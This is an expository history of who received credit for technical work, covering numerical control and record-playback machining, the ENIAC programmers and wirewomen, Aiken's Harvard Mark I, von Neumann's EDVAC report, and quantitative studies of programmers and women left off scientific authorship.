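The skill on such a tape belonged to whoever had made the first part, and none of it had to be put into words. Peaslee pointed out that the recording kept even the adjustments a machinist made without thinking, for example to allow for a tool that was wearing down. The engineers could then edit out his pauses and mistakes. (AI systems that learn from recorded human work also pick up skills that nobody has written down.)

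Record-playback was still not a machinists' technology. Holmes's superior described it as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and the selling point was that a factory could then use cheaper workers for everything else. The engineers did not list royalties for the recorded machinist among its advantages. GE's machinists never used it. The engineers cut the metal for the demonstrations themselves and did not tell the union about the project, so GE's first tapes recorded the engineers' own skill.

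The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, based *Player Piano* (1952) on the project. In the book, engineers record a master machinist, Rudy Hertz, who is flattered to be chosen out of thousands and does not quite understand what the recording is for.

### Numerical control: the part as a list of numbers

The other solution began with John Parsons, whose company in Traverse City, Michigan, made helicopter blades. His workers checked the shape of each blade against metal templates. To make a template, a layout man marked 17 calculated points along a two-foot curve, joined them with a drawing aid, cut along the line and filed the edge smooth. Jerry Wyatt, who did this job, remembered that "some days you have a light hand, some days a heavy hand".

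Parsons asked his engineer Frank Stulen to calculate 200 points instead of 17, using a type of IBM machine that companies normally bought for accounting. Wyatt then drilled a hole at each point on the list, holding his place with a ruler under the line of figures. The holes were so close together that they left ridges only half a thousandth of an inch high, which he filed off. The tolerance improved from nine thousandths of an inch at 17 points to one thousandth at 200.

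Noble describes Wyatt as Parsons's first "machine control". Wyatt soon passed the drilling to the machinist Glenn DeWitt but kept checking the holes against the figures and the figures against the blueprints. He found mistakes in both. He was delighted to be rid of most of the filing. Stulen said the drilling now took no "long-term experience, or feel". Parsons reasoned that if punched cards could produce the figures, they could also move the drill.

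In 1948 the US Air Force was planning aircraft with wing sections so complicated that Parsons doubted whether anyone could machine them by the usual methods. He proposed his own method and won a $200,000 contract in June 1949. He subcontracted the automatic controls to the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The laboratory's machine, demonstrated in 1952, moved the cutter along a continuous path instead of making a series of separate cuts, and it became the model for most later systems.

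With numerical control, a programmer in an office studied the drawing and chose the order of the cuts, the speed of the machine and the path of the tool. The programmer wrote these choices in code, usually with a computer filling in the points along each curve, and the code went onto a tape that drove the machine. The tape therefore held the programmer's plan for machining the part, along with a good deal of mathematics. It may also have held some of the machinist's skill, because the first version of a program often contained errors, which people found by running it on the machine.

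Many years later, the Numerical Control Society named Parsons "the father of numerical control". Stulen, who did the calculations and helped run the demonstration for the Air Force, is much less well known, and Wyatt is known mainly because Noble recorded his recollections. Inventors with no powerful sponsor fared worse. Frederick Cunningham, a physicist, designed a tape-controlled lathe that his employer, the Arma Corporation, demonstrated in 1950, but he never received public credit for it. Cletus Killian devised what he called the "automatic machinist" in the early 1940s, and Albert Thomas built a similar system in the same laboratory. According to Noble, John Diebold's book *Automation* credited Killian's invention to a man who promoted it and Thomas's to the laboratory's owner.

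### Did managers choose the machine that needed machinists least?

Noble argued that record-playback failed largely because it left machinists in charge. A company would have needed a skilled worker to make a new tape for each new part, and a union could have insisted that its members do the job. With numerical control, office staff decided how to cut the part.

His best evidence is what the engineers told him. Earl Troup of GE said that with record-playback the machinist controlled the machine's speed and output, while numerical control shifted control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Another GE engineer recalled that Bethlehem Steel had asked for an automatic grinding machine because its operators were deciding how much to produce, for example, eight finished rolls a day. The company had made the same complaint in Taylor's time, half a century earlier. GE had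 lost a bitter strike in Schenectady in 1946, just as Holmes was starting work.

Most of this is recollection from thirty years later, and the Air Force had destroyed records that Noble wanted. But he also had a document from the time about the Specialmatic, a control that the engineer F. P. Caruthers designed in the late 1950s. A machinist could program it at the machine by putting a set of metal keys in order. In the document, L. A. Leifer, an engineer at a machine-tool company, listed among the Specialmatic's "unfavorable features" that decisions about speeds and the order of operations lay "in the hands of the set-up man and the machine operator". His objection is stronger evidence than the remarks about record-playback, because the Specialmatic did not depend on copying anyone's movements. Caruthers also tried to interest the car workers' union in the control, but the union did nothing.

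One objection to record-playback was that it could not do what the Air Force wanted. A recording can only repeat what a person has already done, and nobody could steer a cutter by hand along five axes at once. One machinery engineer told GE he wanted the machine to do "what I tell it, not what I do". Other objections were that the motors introduced small errors during both recording and playback, that the equipment contained about two hundred electronic tubes, and that GE wouldn't sell directly to the workshops that might have wanted it. The one system GE did sell was for machining aircraft skins, and the buyer soon converted it to a form of numerical control.

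Noble knew these objections and had two answers. He estimated that machinists could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking. He also thought the Air Force's requirements were a choice, since the Soviet Union got good performance from heavier aircraft frames by fitting bigger engines. By his figures, the MiG-19's thrust was 0.70 times its weight and the American F-86's was 0.38. The comparison is unfair because the F-86 was the older design.

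The first answer is better. The Air Force's needs explain why somebody developed and paid for numerical control, but not why a manufacturer of ordinary lathes would turn down the Specialmatic. Notes on Noble's earlier essay *Social Choice in Machine Design* put the military's spending on development alone at $62 million. Noble's wider claim does not depend on managers having plotted against machinists. Numerical control was subsidised, the alternatives had very little money, and many managers were happy with the result. Noble listed the Air Force's specifications and the enthusiasm of computer engineers alongside the wish for control. He was open about siding with labour, and in his preface he called the book a contribution to the labour movement.

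Some on the left disagreed with him. Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity* objected that employers care about profit, and that since Harry Braverman's work in the 1970s most of the American left had equated raising productivity with reducing skill. It added that small workshops might have their own reasons to prefer an alternative to numerical control.

### Who wrote the programs?

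B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, argued in The New York Review of Books in December 1984 that if machinists wrote the programs, numerical control gave them new work and the skill recorded on the tape was still theirs. He had never seen a shop adopt the new machines successfully without an experienced machinist in charge of them, and he said this machinist also planned how to cut the part. Kuttner called this "the opposite of deskilling". He agreed with Noble that programming and cutting had become separate jobs in the aerospace industry, but claimed that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops.

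James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, found its history impressive and its conclusions about deskilling much less persuasive, but he did not accept Kuttner's figure. A 1983 survey by the trade journal *American Machinist* found that 60 per cent of numerically controlled equipment was in plants with more than a hundred employees. Fallows added that the smallest shops were increasing their share of the equipment as prices fell, so Kuttner's description might become more typical.

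Both figures count machines, not the people who programmed them, so neither settles the question. Kuttner's experience is useful, but he was in the business and could speak only for the shops he knew. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, had earlier studied who kept control of the work. In 1968 he found six record-playback machines in use in Britain. Machinists on these, and on others that workers programmed by hand at the machine, still controlled the job and earned the same rates as on ordinary equipment. Christenson doubted this would last, because most firms wanted to move the decisions to the planning department.

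By the 1990s some machinists had learned to program. Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, used paper-and-pencil tasks to compare 30 machinists, 8 machine operators and 7 engineers with varying amounts of training in machining and programming. They wanted to see how computer-controlled machines might change the way people think about the work. Because the study examined what people knew, it can't show how many machinists in ordinary factories wrote their own programs.

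## ENIAC and the Harvard Mark I, 1944 to 1946

During the Second World War the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about two hundred women as human computers to calculate the paths of shells. It also paid the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering to build a machine that could do the same arithmetic. Historians generally call this machine, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer (ENIAC), the first general-purpose electronic digital computer. ENIAC did the arithmetic automatically, but someone first had to plan how to spread each calculation over its forty panels and then connect the panels with cables. The Army gave this job to six of the women. Their work resembled that of a numerical-control programmer in the next decade, except that they also plugged in the cables and hunted for broken parts.

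When the Army and the newspapers announced ENIAC in February 1946, they left out the six women who programmed it. Since the 1990s the six have become famous as the first computer programmers, and some historians now argue that their fame has caused others to be overlooked, including the women who built the machine.

### Putting a trajectory on ENIAC

Kathleen McNulty became a computer for the Army in 1942, a few weeks after graduating in mathematics. *When Computers Were Women* (Light 1999) quotes her description of the work. A computer calculated a shell's position at every tenth of a second of its flight, and each step took about fifteen multiplications and a square root. The shell wobbled when it slowed to about the speed of sound, and she might then have to shorten the step to a hundredth of a second.

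In their usual form the equations are

dvₓ/dt = −E·vₓ

dvᵧ/dt = −E·vᵧ − g

where vₓ and vᵧ are the shell's horizontal and vertical speeds, g is gravity, and E is the drag of the air, which changes with the shell's overall speed and its height. (The square root comes from combining the two speeds into one.) Suppose a shell is climbing at 1,000 feet per second and E is 0.05. In a tenth of a second, drag takes off 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 5 feet per second and gravity takes off 3.2. The upward speed falls to 991.8, and the shell rises by about 99.6 feet. The computer then looks up a new value of E and starts again. The women used more accurate versions of this step and checked their figures every four lines. A single trajectory took between twenty minutes and several days, depending on the equipment.

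ENIAC went through similar steps, but in 1946 it did not read a list of instructions. Haigh and Priestley (2016), in *Working on ENIAC*, explain that cables carried control pulses between units, and that switches on each unit determined what it did when a pulse arrived. Twenty of the units were accumulators, each of which stored a ten-digit number and could add another number to it. To update the shell's height, an operator set one accumulator to send its number and another to receive it, and ran a cable to both for the starting pulse. Another cable carried the finishing pulse to the units that acted next. Banks of hand-set switches called function tables held the figures for air resistance. A unit called the master programmer counted the repetitions and started the next round.

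Several of ENIAC's units could work at the same time, and a multiplication took more than ten times as long as an addition. The planners had to keep track of every pulse, because if a cable triggered an addition too early, the accumulator received a number that wasn't ready.

ENIAC's advantage was speed. At McNulty's fifteen multiplications a step, calculating a 40-second flight takes 400 steps and 6,000 multiplications. ENIAC did about 300 multiplications a second, so the multiplications would take about 20 seconds.

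### The six operators

Much of what is known about how the six women did this comes from *The Women of ENIAC*. W. Barkley Fritz, who had programmed ENIAC from 1948, asked the surviving women in 1995 to write down what they remembered. They had worked in pairs: Betty Jean Jennings with Elizabeth "Betty" Snyder, Ruth Lichterman with Marlyn Wescoff, and McNulty with Frances Bilas. Lichterman and Wescoff calculated a complete test trajectory by hand, in the order ENIAC would follow, so that the group could compare the results step by step. McNulty was good at reusing parts of the set-up to make it smaller. Jennings described herself and Snyder as "the workhorses", who finished the remaining details.

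ENIAC's first programmers had no manual. They were given the wiring diagrams and told to work out how the machine operated and then how to program it. They questioned the engineers, especially Arthur Burks and Harry Huskey. John Mauchly, the physicist who had proposed ENIAC, explained the accumulators to Jennings and Snyder. Adele Goldstine, a mathematician who had recruited and taught many of the human computers, wrote the full technical report, but it came out only in June 1946.

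Accounts differ on how the Army chose the six. Herman Goldstine, Adele's husband and the Army's representative at the Moore School, told Light that he had assigned "six of the best computers". Lila Todd, who supervised one of the eight sections, remembered a meeting at which each supervisor had to pick someone she could spare from urgent work. The supervisors were not eligible. Jennings had been in Philadelphia only a few months and was the second alternate on the list. She got a place because one woman did not want to give up a nice apartment and another would not cut short her holiday.

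About two weeks before the public announcement, the Goldstines asked Snyder and Jennings whether their trajectory program was ready to demonstrate. They said it was, although they had not yet put it on the machine. They worked nights and weekends, and the dean left them a bottle of liquor to encourage them. On the last night the program ran correctly except that the shell did not stop when it reached the ground. They gave up at about 2 a.m. Snyder worked out the answer in her sleep, came in the next morning and changed one switch on the master programmer.

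Herman Goldstine gave a different account in his 1972 history of computing, which Light quotes. He wrote that he and Adele had prepared the demonstration problems, with "some help on the simpler problems from John Holberton and his girls". Adele said in an affidavit for a patent case that she had worked with Holberton, the operators' supervisor, and his group to program each of the problems. ENIAC ran more than one problem that day, so the Goldstines may well have prepared others. Jennings's account of the trajectory is much more detailed and fits Adele's account better than Herman's, though Jennings was recalling the events 49 years later.

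Finding faults was as much a part of the job as planning. Jennings wrote that the women could trace a fault almost to the individual vacuum tube, because they knew both the problem and the machine. An operator could run ENIAC one step at a time to see where a calculation went wrong. Later operators also had to deal with cleaners, who sometimes knocked out a cable with a mop and plugged it back into any free socket. By Haigh and Priestley's figures, ENIAC still did only two hours of productive work a week in December 1947. The staff spent 17 per cent of the machine's time setting up and testing problems and 49 per cent checking and repairing the hardware.

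### The women who built the machine

In *Innovators Assemble* (Communications of the ACM, 2015), Haigh and Priestley count seven people at the end of 1944 in the engineering group that designed ENIAC, and the equivalent of 34 full-time workers in production. Most of the people who built it were women, whose job titles were "wireman", "technician" and "assembler". They worked in shifts through 1944 and 1945, threading miles of wire through the panels and soldering about half a million joints.

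Some of the women who wired ENIAC had come from factories that made electronic equipment. Fritz admitted in 1996 that he knew who had supervised them but not their names. About fifty of the names for 1944 survive in the project's accounting and personnel records, and Thomas Haigh, Mark Priestley and Crispin Rope printed them in a footnote in their book *ENIAC in Action* (2016). According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, Haigh told an audience at Pennsylvania that all they could do for these women was "make them a footnote to history". The list does not record which woman wired which panel, or whether any of them suggested a better way to do it. Haigh and Priestley also name the project's secretary, Isabelle Jay, and a draughtswoman, Marjorie Santa Maria.

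The quality of the soldering mattered because a bad joint could look exactly like a mistake in the program. Homer Spence, a soldier who maintained ENIAC and later married Frances Bilas, found so many bad joints that he eventually resoldered every joint on the machine. The women may have done poor work, or half a million joints made in a wartime hurry may simply have included many bad ones.

### The publicity of February 1946

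ENIAC had two public showings, a press demonstration on 1 February and a formal dedication on 15 February. In press releases quoted by Light, the War Department credited "a pioneering group of Moore School experts" and named three people as mainly responsible: J. Presper Eckert for engineering, Mauchly for the fundamental ideas, and Herman Goldstine for mathematics.

T. R. Kennedy of the *New York Times* reported on 15 February that ENIAC had solved a problem in 15 seconds that would have taken "several weeks' work by a trained man". Another problem would have kept 100 trained men busy for a year. Light objects that the 15 seconds did not include the time the women had spent setting the problem up, and that the people doing the work by hand would almost all have been women, because the Army hired hardly anyone else as computers. Kennedy wrote that Mauchly and Eckert had "invented and perfected"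 the machine, with assistance from "many others at the school".

Newspapers also described the machine's abilities as intelligent, and it became known as a "giant electronic brain". No reporter seems to have applied either term to the people who had been doing the same calculations. In *Coding Used to Be a Woman's Job*, the historian Janet Abbate describes the early attitude as "a general sense that the computer itself was doing the work". As with Babbage's engine, visitors saw the machine produce answers but not the weeks of preparation.

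One of the steps at which the six operators' names dropped out can be traced to January 1946, when Herman Goldstine returned a set of photographs to the Army with suggested captions. The captions named Bilas, Jennings, Lichterman, Snyder and Wescoff, as well as Akrevoe Kondopria, who worked for the Moore School, and described each woman as setting switches, plugging in a cable or standing at a panel. But Goldstine thought many of the pictures were too poor to publish, so the captions went into a file. A second photographer, who was writing an article for *Science*, told Adele Goldstine that his colour shots had turned out nicely but that he had not meant them for publication. His article did not mention the women.

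The picture that became famous, in the *New York Times*, shows a man in uniform plugging in wires, with two women far behind him. When the Army used it in a recruiting advertisement that October, somebody cropped the women out. The advertisement was aimed at men, which explains the crop but does not justify it. Two years later, many copies of a widely circulated publicity photograph left out another operator, Homé McAllister, who stood at its left edge.

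### Light's argument and the recovery of the names

In a 1999 article, the historian of science Jennifer Light points out that the government spent the war urging women to take up technical work and boasting about those who did, yet the War Department did not mention the women on one of its most impressive projects. She argues that employers had already classed their work as clerical. Computing had become a women's job by 1942, and the Army graded human computers as "subprofessional". The operators' job grew out of computing, while designing hardware was men's work and carried the prestige. The job grade then shaped the publicity and, later, the histories.

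Light's best evidence is the gap between the operators' job grade and the work they did. Unlike the workers Taylor and Braverman wrote about, the operators needed more skill after the machine arrived, because they had to understand its circuits as well as the mathematics. Men did the same job at the Navy's proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia, where they operated the Mark II computer. Herman Goldstine told Light that the men he employed as programmers were generally "lousy" at it because they wanted doctorates and saw the work as temporary.

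It is harder to show that the women went unnamed because of their sex rather than their junior rank. But the Moore School's publicity folder held profiles of about a dozen people, including Spence, who was a private, and another enlisted man who maintained the machine. The only woman profiled was Adele Goldstine. Since a private had a profile and the six operators did not, low rank cannot be the whole reason, although the Army may also have preferred to publicise its own soldiers.

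Light found a smaller version of the same pattern among the teachers of a mathematics course for women soldiers. The archives list nine women instructors, but later accounts mention only Adele Goldstine, Mary Mauchly and Mildred Kramer, who all had husbands at the university or on the project.

The six were never completely forgotten. Herman Goldstine printed all their names in his 1972 book, two of them slightly wrong, but few readers noticed, and histories tended to reproduce the photographs without saying who was in them. Kathy Kleiman came across the women while researching her undergraduate thesis, according to Penn Today's *The world's first general purpose computer turns 75*. She spent years making a film about them and published a book, *Proving Ground*, in 2022. All six entered the Women in Technology Hall of Fame in 1997. The introduction to an extract from the book, *Hitting the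 Books*, presents the women's names and deeds as lost until Kleiman found them. That overlooks Goldstine's list and Fritz's article, but Kleiman did more than anyone else to make the six famous.

### Were they the first programmers?

Haigh, Priestley and Rope accept that the women's work was skilled and essential, but they object to the label "first programmers" for several reasons.

The Army hired the six women as operators. By the mid-1950s, programmers wrote instructions at a desk, keypunch clerks punched them onto cards, and operators ran the machine. The ENIAC women did some of all three, but operating took up most of their time with the machine. ENIAC's writable memory held only 200 digits, so a large job meant repeatedly punching intermediate results on cards, sorting the cards and feeding them back in. Calling the women programmers emphasizes the part of their work that later became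 prestigious and ignores the part that became almost blue-collar. The *Communications* article argues that this treats gender as important to history while ignoring class.

They were also not the first to plan a calculation for ENIAC. Burks had drawn detailed set-up and timing diagrams for the trajectory problem by the end of 1943, and his work influenced the design of the master programmer. Some popular accounts have the women discovering, just before the demonstration, that this unit could repeat a sequence of operations. In ENIAC in Action's *ENIAC Errors in Isaacson's The Innovators*, the three historians reply that the engineers had designed it to do so. They are mainly responding to Walter Isaacson's 2014 bestseller, and they reject both halves of his claim that all the engineers who built ENIAC's hardware were men and all its programmers were women.

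Finally, Haigh and Priestley think the story replaces a few great men with a few great women. It leaves out Adele Goldstine, the women who soldered the joints, and Klára von Neumann, who in 1948 coded what they call the first modern computer program run. The program simulated nuclear chain reactions in about 800 instructions, which ENIAC read as numerical codes after the laboratory had changed how the machine worked. They see a Matthew effect among women too. Grace Hopper is widely credited with the programming language COBOL, but Jean Sammet, who is little known outside computing, contributed more to its design.

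The surviving documents, including Burks's diagrams, the accounting records and ENIAC's operating log, mostly support their account of dates and job titles. According to the log, the first big job, a calculation about a hydrogen bomb for the Los Alamos laboratory, was in December 1945, not October as Jennings remembered. The women's admirers overstate their role most clearly when describing this job. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes the Los Alamos physicists as relying on the programming skill of operators "who alone knew how to handle so many operations". Jennings wrote that the six women were not directly involved in that program "except as operators setting switches and connecting cables", and that the physicists did the programming with help from the Goldstines and Mauchly.

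The women's recollections are stronger on the trajectory problem. Jennings wrote that in the autumn of 1945 the six were "assigned the job of programming" it. She describes planning the steps, timing them, making a test case and finding the bug, which programmers still do. Burks drew his diagrams for a machine that did not yet exist, and nobody has shown that the women copied their set-up from his. The vocabulary of the time doesn't settle much. Women's eNews' *Women Were First Computer Programmers* (2012) reports that people in the 1940s called them "coders", while Goldstine's captions call them "operators". But the same captions mention "program switches" and a "program cable", so people were already programming ENIAC even if nobody yet had the job title.

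Calling the six "programmers" therefore seems fair, although programming was only part of their job. The case for "first" is much weaker. If it means the first person to plan a calculation for ENIAC, Burks has a better claim. If it means the first people employed specifically to program, Haigh and Priestley propose a group that the Moore School set up under an Army contract in March 1947. It included men, but Jennings, by then Jean Bartik, led it. The school's director of research hesitated over the contract because, she eventually realised, he was afraid she would get pregnant and leave.

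Ada Lovelace, a mathematician and friend of Babbage, has an older claim. Her 1843 notes on his planned Analytical Engine include a table showing how it would calculate a Bernoulli number, part of a sequence used in algebra. Many people call this table the first program. Haigh and Priestley point out that it shows how the values in the engine's store would change during the calculation, so it is a record of a run and not a set of instructions. A separate one-line expression in the notes supplies the repetitions that the table lacks. Even with that expression, Babbage would have needed further cards to tell the engine which numbers to work on.

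The public account of ENIAC changed quickly between its 70th and 80th anniversaries. In February 2016 the ENIAC Programmers Project complained in *70th ENIAC Anniversary Missing ENIAC Programmers!* (2016) that the University of Pennsylvania was still not celebrating the six. Haigh gave his talk about the women whom the six had eclipsed at the same anniversary. For the 80th, in February 2026, the university's own account, Magubane (2026), *Penn's ENIAC, the World's First Electronic Computer, Turns 80*, which Penn Today also carried, opened by saying that Eckert and Mauchly "built" ENIAC, then named all six women as "the first digital-age programmers". Kleiman gave the keynote at a celebration in West Chester, Pennsylvania, on "The Incredible People of the ENIAC Team", according to the programme for *ENIAC 80 celebration live! this Sunday (Feb. 15)*. The six now have a secure place in the official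 story, although wirewomen did most of the physical work of building ENIAC.

### Howard Aiken and the IBM engineers

Engineers, too, could lose credit to someone of higher standing. In 1937 Howard Aiken, then a graduate student at Harvard, proposed a large automatic calculator. IBM agreed to build it and assigned the design to Clair Lake, Francis Hamilton and Benjamin Durfee at its plant in Endicott, New York. They made it largely from the counting wheels and relays used in IBM's punched-card machines. The machine, which IBM called the Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator, followed instructions on a punched paper tape. It was far slower than the later ENIAC but did not need rewiring for each new problem.

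IBM presented the machine to Harvard in August 1944. Harvard's press release named Aiken as the inventor and gave IBM's engineers hardly any credit. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, was furious and nearly stayed away from the ceremony. Aiken built his later machines without the company, and most people came to know the first one as the Harvard Mark I, a name that doesn't mention IBM.

Aiken had a real claim to credit, since he had the idea for the machine and decided what kinds of calculation it should do. But he did not know how to do those calculations with IBM's parts, and working that out can also count as conception under the legal test of inventorship. The patent, for which IBM applied in 1945, named Lake, Hamilton, Durfee and Aiken as inventors, but newspapers had already told their readers that there was only one.

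Aiken also liked to present himself as Babbage's successor. The historian I. Bernard Cohen, whom the *Communications* article cites, found that Aiken knew very little about Babbage's machines when he wrote his proposal. Cohen concluded that Aiken "praised Babbage to enhance his own stature".

### Von Neumann's name on the "First Draft"

Eckert and Mauchly received most of the credit for ENIAC, but much less for its successor, EDVAC. In the spring of 1945 they and their colleagues met several times to discuss its design with John von Neumann, a famous mathematician who was advising the Army. Von Neumann then wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. It described a computer that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so that changing the program does not require moving cables. Most computers since have used this design.

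Herman Goldstine had "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" typed and sent it out in June 1945. The cover listed the Army contract, the Moore School and one author, John von Neumann. Readers credited him with the ideas, and engineers still speak of the "von Neumann architecture".

Isaacson suggested that von Neumann had left blank spaces for references to other people's work, which would make the omission Goldstine's fault. Haigh, Priestley and Rope doubt it. Nobody has found von Neumann's manuscript, and the gaps in the two surviving typed versions are for figures, symbols and references to other parts of the same report. So there is no good evidence that von Neumann meant to credit anyone at the Moore School in this paper, though he may not have expected Goldstine to circulate a first draft so widely.

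It is harder to establish who had the ideas, because the participants later contradicted one another and the notes of the meetings are inconclusive. In a progress report of September 1945, Eckert and Mauchly thanked von Neumann for his contributions, but dated the idea of storing instructions and numbers in the same kind of device to a proposal of January 1944, before von Neumann had joined the discussions. Eckert did write the January 1944 proposal, but the three historians think that people have misread it, and they know of no document showing that he and Mauchly had a clear plan for a single memory before they met von Neumann. Isaacson also placed Jennings in the 1945 meetings, arguing with von Neumann, but she had not yet joined the project, and her memoir describes meetings in 1947.

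Von Neumann wrote the *First Draft*, so his name belonged on it, but it was a mistake to treat authorship as proof of invention. Eckert and Mauchly lost patent rights as well as reputation. In the United States an inventor had one year after publication to apply for a patent. In 1947 the Army's lawyers decided that the *First Draft* counted as a publication, so it was too late for anyone to patent the ideas in it. Eckert and Mauchly did get a patent on ENIAC, but a federal judge struck it down in 1973. His reasons included the publication of the *First Draft* too long before they applied, and his finding that they had taken the basic idea of an electronic computer from John Atanasoff, a physicist in Iowa.

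## Programmers thanked in footnotes and other measurements of missing credit

Historians eventually went looking for the ENIAC programmers because the machine was famous, but hardly anyone looks for the people who ran the calculations behind ordinary scientific papers. Measuring how often such people went unnamed requires comparing a list of those who did the work with a list of those who got the credit. Over the past decade, several groups have found ways to compile both.

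### Programmers in the acknowledgements, 1970 to 1990

Emilia Huerta-Sánchez, a population geneticist, remembered a classic paper in her field that thanked Jennifer Smith "for ably programming and executing all the computations". According to Nextgov's *The History of Women in Science Is Hidden in Plain Sight* (2019), she found it odd that Smith was not an author. After seeing *Hidden Figures*, a film about Black women mathematicians at NASA, she and the biologist Rori Rohlfs recruited students to find out whether there were more women like Smith.

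For *Illuminating Women's Hidden Contribution to Historical Theoretical Population Genetics*, a 2019 paper in *Genetics* by Dung, López and colleagues, students went through all 883 articles published in *Theoretical Population Biology* from 1970 to 1990. They recorded the authors' names and those of anyone thanked in the acknowledgements for writing or running computer programs. They then classified everyone as a man or a woman where they could, and asked older scientists about some of the ambiguous names.

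The students found 46 programmers in the acknowledgements: 19 women, 25 men and two they could not classify. Women made up 43.2 per cent of the programmers they could classify. Among the authors they could classify, 80 were women and 998 were men, so women made up 7.4 per cent. Even if all 164 unclassified authors had been women, the share would have been below 20 per cent.

The pattern comes almost entirely from the 1970s, when 17 of the 29 programmers whose gender could be identified were women, compared with two of 15 from 1980 on.

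Nobody counted the programmers who were listed as authors, so these figures can't show whether women who programmed were less likely to become authors than men who did. Huerta-Sánchez said in Brown University's *New study reveals the 'Hidden Figures' of computational biology* (2019) that it was common practice not to consider female programmers for authorship. But the 25 men in the acknowledgements suggest that the custom applied to programmers regardless of sex. Dung and colleagues attribute it to the authorship norms of the time.

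The custom faded in the 1980s. William Hill, who had supervised Smith at the University of Edinburgh, told the team that programming passed to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who did become authors. Nextgov concluded that programmers began to receive authorship only when men began doing the work. The dates fit that conclusion, but the work was also passing from assistants to trainee scientists in those years, and 46 people are too few to separate the two explanations.

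Another objection is that the programmers did routine work that would not earn authorship today either. Rohlfs replied that authors kept going back to the same people. Smith appears in the acknowledgements of at least six papers, and Hill said that she devised algorithms for analyses that others had described to her only in words. This is a good answer for Smith and for the two other programmers who appear more than once, but it is only weak evidence about the rest.

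Margaret Wu was a research assistant at Monash University in Australia when G. A. Watterson published the 1975 paper that introduced Watterson's estimator, a measure of genetic diversity still in wide use. Watterson was the only author, and he thanked Wu "for help with the numerical work, and in particular for computing table I". Other papers have cited it more than 3,400 times.

Wu told the team that she had taught herself to program on the job, and that her work for various papers included developing algorithms and estimators. Nextgov goes further, saying that she helped create Watterson's estimator, but the acknowledgement is evidence only that she did the calculations. That work might well have made her an author today. She took her doctorate in her forties, after two decades as a statistician and mathematics teacher, and later joined the faculty of the University of Melbourne. She had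 not known how often people cited the paper, and laughed when she found out.

Dung and colleagues chose the journal because it covered their own field, and they suspected that other fields would look similar. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) suggests that some people who write code still go without authorship. It matched papers' authors to the accounts that had contributed code to the same projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In 5,694 of 19,900 papers, or 28.6 per cent, at least one code contributor did not match any author.

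That figure is probably too high. When Brown and colleagues checked 200 of the unmatched contributors by hand, 39 per cent were non-authors, 30.5 per cent looked like authors whom the software had missed, and the rest were unclear. Some of the non-authors had done very little. The study did not examine gender, so it cannot show whether the pattern of the 1970s has survived. It found no decline in unmatched contributors over the years it covered.

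### People on the payroll but not on the paper

An acknowledgement at least leaves a name in print. In *Women are credited less in science than men*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) used university payrolls to find people whose names might appear nowhere in a paper. These payrolls record who was paid from each research grant, for how many days and under what job title.

The economists used records from 57 US campuses for 2013 to 2016 to identify research teams, each made up of a lead scientist and everyone whose wages came from that scientist's grants. They matched the 9,778 teams, which included 128,859 people, to the 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents the teams produced from 2014 to 2016.

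The simplest measure is whether a person appeared as an author or inventor on anything in that time. Of the men, 21.17 per cent did, compared with 12.15 per cent of the women, a raw gap of 9.02 percentage points. But the men and women tended to have different jobs. Nearly half of the women were research staff, compared with 29 per cent of the men, and research staff seldom become authors whatever their sex. About 20 per cent of the men were faculty members, who often become authors, compared with 11 per cent of the women.

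To take the jobs out of the comparison, Ross and colleagues kept the gap within each job and weighted it by that job's share of all the staff:

| Job | Share of all staff | Women ever named | Men ever named | Gap in points | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 14.85% | 41.25% | 48.86% | 7.61 | 1.13 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 8.63% | 22.35% | 27.31% | 4.96 | 0.43 |
| Graduate student | 24.15% | 14.97% | 21.37% | 6.40 | 1.55 |
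| Research staff | 35.41% | 6.59% | 11.01% | 4.42 | 1.57 |
| Undergraduate | 16.96% | 2.22% | 3.10% | 0.88 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to 4.82 points before rounding. So if men and women had held the same mix of jobs, about 19.2 per cent of the men and 14.4 per cent of the women would have been named on something. The other 4.20 points of the raw gap, a little under half, come from men and women holding different jobs.

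The adjusted gap could be too small or too big. If some women were still research staff because earlier supervisors had left them off papers, part of the missing credit is in the 4.20 points. "Research staff" is also a broad title, and if the women who held it did more administration and fewer experiments than the men, part of the 4.82-point gap comes from women who had no claim to authorship.

Ross and colleagues also calculated the chance that a team member would be named on any particular article or patent. After adjusting for job title, days worked, date of publication and whether the person led the team, and comparing men and women within the same team, they found that women were 13.24 per cent less likely than men to be named on an article and 58.40 per cent less likely to be named on a patent. These are relative differences between small chances, since most members of a team do not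 appear on most of its papers. The average chance for an article was about 3.2 per cent, so the gap is 0.42 percentage points, or roughly four fewer namings in every thousand opportunities.

The patent gap is larger but harder to interpret. American law asks who conceived the invention, and a payroll cannot show that.

The study found no significant gap for articles that nobody had cited. Women were about 20 per cent less likely to be named on articles with 25 citations. In an *Author Correction* (2023), the team changed a sentence that had called the adjusted gap statistically significant for every job title except undergraduates. The new wording is only that the gap "remains" for them. The main results did not change.

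Payrolls don't record who did what, so the team also surveyed scientists. About 43 per cent of the women and 38 per cent of the men said they had been left off a paper they had contributed to. Among those who gave a reason, 49 per cent of the women and 39 per cent of the men said that others had underestimated their contribution, while men were more likely to say that they had not done enough to be an author. The women may have done more, or they may have judged their own work by a different standard. Only 2,660 of the 28,000 scientists answered, and all of them had published at least once, so the survey missed anyone who had never been named as an author.

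Later research suggests that reputation matters as well as gender. *Dissecting the Gender Divide* (Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano, 2025) compared more than 20,000 authors with 60,000 people thanked in the acknowledgements of papers published from 2016 to 2021 in seven Public Library of Science (PLOS) journals. Women were more likely than men to be thanked instead of named as authors, especially for investigation and analysis. But when a highly cited and a less cited scientist worked together, the highly cited one was more likely to be an author, whether a man or a woman, which looks like Merton's Matthew effect. Highly cited women did even better than highly cited men.

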